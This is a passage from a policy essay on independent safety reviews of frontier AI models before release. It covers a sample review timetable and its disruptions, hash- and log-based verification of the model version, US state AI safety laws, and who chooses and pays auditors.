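| Reply | Friday, April 30 (day 15) | Developer | Written answer, with the hash of any repaired version | The reviewer decides without it |
| Decision | Friday, May 7 (day 20) | Reviewer | Signed decision and a one-page public summary | The expiry rule applies |
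| Release | Tuesday, May 18 | Developer | Hash of the version that customers use | The developer loses sales (releasing before the decision would breach the standstill) |
| Publication | Thursday, June 17 (30 days after release) | Reviewer | Full public report | The register shows who is holding it up |

The public summary comes out 11 days before launch, which gives outsiders time to object. The developer loses a little secrecy, though the code name hides some of what competitors want to know.

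The developer could skip the spare week and plan to launch on Monday, May 10. That would save eight days, or $24 million at the first section's figure of $3 million a day. But a serious finding in the last days of the review would then postpone a launch the developer had already announced, and the reviewer would know it. If the developer keeps the spare week and Heron needs no repair, the developer can still launch early.

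### Five disturbances

| Disturbance | Review window | Decision due | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | April 12 to May 7 | May 7 | May 18 |
| Notice arrives three weeks late | April 26 to May 21 | May 21 | June 1 |
| Developer retrains the model on day 12 | May 3 to May 28 | May 28 | June 8 |
| Rival releases on day 15 | April 12 to May 7, or to May 5 if the reviewer finishes early | May 7 or May 5 | May 18 or May 6 |
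| Reviewer has three models and no outside help | April 12 to May 21 | May 28 | June 8 |
| "Preview" opens to a million users on day 8 | April 12 to May 7 | May 7 | May 18, with the preview closed until then |

**Late notice.** The developer gives notice on March 10, three weeks late. Forty-five days later is Saturday, April 24, so the window opens on Monday, April 26, and the developer can submit the model as late as April 20. The delay is only two weeks because the original plan gave a week more notice than the minimum. The reviewer could waive the rest of the delay if it was ready sooner, but the register should show every waiver, since developers will ask for them.

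**Retraining.** The developer hands over a retrained Heron on Tuesday, April 27. The reviewer certifies it by Friday, and a new window opens on May 3. The second review may finish early because the reviewer has already built its tests.

If the retraining only repairs a flaw from the interim findings, the reviewer gets the eight days that remain in the original window and the decision stays on May 7. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to call an upgrade a repair. Reviewers can use test scores to settle some disputes over which it is. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A reviewer shouldn't accept a jump that large as a repair.

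**A rival's release.** The rival launches on Friday, April 30, and no date changes automatically. The reviewer spends the next three business days comparing the rival's model with Heron. If Heron is no more dangerous and has passed the core tests, the reviewer can end the window on May 5 and the developer can launch the next day. Otherwise the original dates stand.

In the first section's example, each day of waiting after a rival's launch cost the developer $10 million. Waiting until May 18 would therefore cost $180 million, while launching on May 6 would cost $60 million. Even if the reviewer uses the whole window, a clean decision on May 7 would let the developer launch on May 10, at a cost of $100 million. A developer that knows these dates in advance has less reason to panic.

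The reviewer has two teams, and review windows for three models open on April 12. It knew about the clash by February 17, which gives it almost eight weeks to hire an outside evaluator. If it hires one, Heron's dates don't change.

If it doesn't, nobody tests Heron until a team is free on May 10. The core tests are unfinished at the deadline, so the expiry rule extends the review to May 21 and gives the named official until May 28 to decide. The developer loses three weeks through no fault of its own, and Heron gets half the testing promised in the commitment.

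On Wednesday, April 21, the developer opens Heron to a million people and calls it a preview. Under the definition proposed earlier, this is a release, so the developer has breached the standstill and must close the preview while the review continues. The full report is now due on May 21, because its 30 days run from the first use by outsiders.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't count it as deployment when a developer gives a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of researching, developing, or evaluating" it. A developer could try to use this exception for a public release by calling it a preview. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" in November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. People using a chatbot for everyday tasks are hardly evaluators, but a developer could argue that they are. Limiting previews to,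 for example, 200 named testers under contract would leave less room for that argument.

Without a rule, officials can only ask developers to limit access to a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos any further. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request.

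### Checking the dates and the version

An outside service can time-stamp each submission by signing its hash together with the date. The developer then can't claim to have submitted Heron on April 6 if it did so a week later. But a stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. If the developer had finished Heron in January and used it internally for weeks before giving notice, the stamps would not show the delay.

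Server logs can help check whether the timetable was kept. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected to the developer's servers and what they did there, to keep evaluators from leaking secrets. The same logs would show, for example, if a reviewer's password didn't work until day 4.

Hashes help check whether the reviewer tested the model that customers got. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The reviewer would hash Heron's weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards separately, then hash the list of results to get a single code for the public register. Nobody can work back from that code to the weights. A short system prompt is easier to guess, so the developer should add random characters to it before the reviewer hashes it.

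On release day, the same calculation should give the same code. Anyone can check this for an open-weight model. If Heron runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders can't see the files, so the reviewer has to run the calculation there. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer, might eventually let the hardware certify what it is running. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves as a way to give evaluators deeper access, but warn that such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations first.

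A hash can also raise false alarms. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely even though the model's behaviour may change only slightly. The developer should therefore submit the rounded version if that is what it will sell. Even then, a match on May 18 doesn't show which version customers are using on May 19.

The reviewer can watch for later changes by keeping a secret set of questions and asking them again after the release. If a change affects 1% of answers, 500 questions would reveal at least one difference with probability

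1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The same model can give slightly different answers on different machines, though, so the reviewer first needs to measure how often that happens.

A public register of start and end dates lets anyone spot a short review or a missing report. It can't reveal a model that the developer never entered or show how good the tests were. Clinical trials have a similar register, and American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on it within a year. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials. The researchers could count the breaches because the dates were public, but sponsors had still missed most of the deadlines, and regulators hadn't yet fined anyone.

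The reviewer should also have the right to publish that its access was too short. This can expose problems that dates alone don't show, such as a model that kept crashing or documents that arrived on the last day. But a reviewer that wants another contract might not use this right. It would be better to require every report to state, in a fixed form and without the developer's approval, the days of working access, the version tested and any unfinished tests. Reviewers who had enough time would have to include the statement too, so it wouldn't look like an accusation.

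Employees can report things that leave no record outside the company, such as an instruction to delay notice or a customer with secret access. They can also be mistaken, or keep quiet because they own shares in the company. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets them sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Illinois law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents. A sales manager who knew about a customer's secret access might not qualify, although other employment law might help. A review commitment should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and should explicitly let them report breaches of the timetable.

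Finally, a periodic audit can compare all these records with one another, although it comes too late to stop the release. Suppose a developer has 12 reviews in a year and cuts two short. An auditor who examines four at random has only a 58% chance of finding at least one of the two. Checking dates takes little time, so the auditor should check them for all 12 reviews and use sampling for slower work, such as interviewing reviewers.

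Audits also vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. It argues that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

### What current law checks

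*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an attempt to have developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies powers to verify what the developers claim.

So far, disclosure is much stronger than verification. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on its safety assessments before it deploys a new model, so outsiders can at least compare the report's date with the deployment date. But Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds no requirement for an independent audit and no dedicated regulator. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them among the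 provisions that SB 53 dropped.

California's attorney general can sue a developer that cuts short a review promised in its framework, but only after finding out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but its prediction seems plausible. The Carnegie study concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. According to the study, the state must still decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks must contain. Requiring them to include review dates would be an easy improvement.

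Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety and disclosure rules. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require that they be read on site and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must cover any material breaches, the developer's internal controls and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

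These audits would catch a developer breaking a promise in its framework, but they don't set a minimum review period. They would also come too late for Heron, because the duty to follow a framework begins in 2028 as well. Even the attorney general sees only the redacted report.

California's registry law starts a year later, on January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must keep their records for ten years and describe in their reports any "material gaps" in the evidence or access they had. This is close to the statement about short access proposed above, but the report goes to the developer and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

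SB 813, which Newsom signed around the same time, sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither law appears to require developers to hire one. In November 2026, Newsom's expert panel recommended mandatory independent testing, but the legislature would have to pass a law requiring it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer does both. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. But the auditor knows that the developer can hire someone else the following year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Next Web (2026) points out that in METR's investigation of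 OpenAI's agents, OpenAI was the subject, supplied the tool and paid for the computing.

No published study seems to have measured how the choice of auditor affects findings about AI models. The best evidence comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on randomly chosen factories. Officials assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor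 away from the factories.

Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's during those years, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged the companies.

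AI evaluators might resist this pressure better, since there are few of them and their reputations depend on being believed. But they also have more room for leniency that nobody can prove, because a judgment about whether a model is dangerous is harder to check than a pollution reading, which is fairly easy to repeat.

Newsom's panel suggested that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, and that it license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough. Under its plan, auditors would also give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state might assign an auditor that isn't good enough, since few organisations can test the most capable models. Choosing at random among auditors qualified for the particular tests would reduce that risk. A levy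 on all developers could fund the auditors.

The EU already has a scientific panel that developers neither choose nor pay. According to The Next Web, its 60 independent experts can issue an alert that allows the European Commission to investigate a model. A third of them together can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel advises on risks but doesn't audit every release.

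People also move between these organisations. The Carnegie study discloses that since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These moves aren't improper, but they show how small the field is. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months, and individual auditors can't look for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job there, but the final law has no waiting period.

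### Ten questions for judging a commitment

1. What event makes a review due, and could the developer avoid it by renaming or postponing something?
2. Does "release" include partners, previews and free trials?
3. How many business days does the reviewer get at minimum, and who decides when the first one begins?
4. Will the reviewer test the same version that customers get, and will it also see that version without its safeguards?
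5. If the window ends without a decision, may the developer release the model?
6. Who can stop the release, and can someone who wants to ship overrule or replace that person?
7. On the day a rival launches, would breaking the promise cost the developer more than keeping it?
8. Who can weaken the promise, how much notice must they give, and would the change apply to a model already in training?
9. Who chooses and pays the reviewer, and can the reviewer publish its findings without the developer's approval?
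10. Which dates and records will be public? If a stranger couldn't use them to work out whether the developer kept its promise, the other nine answers are hard to rely on.
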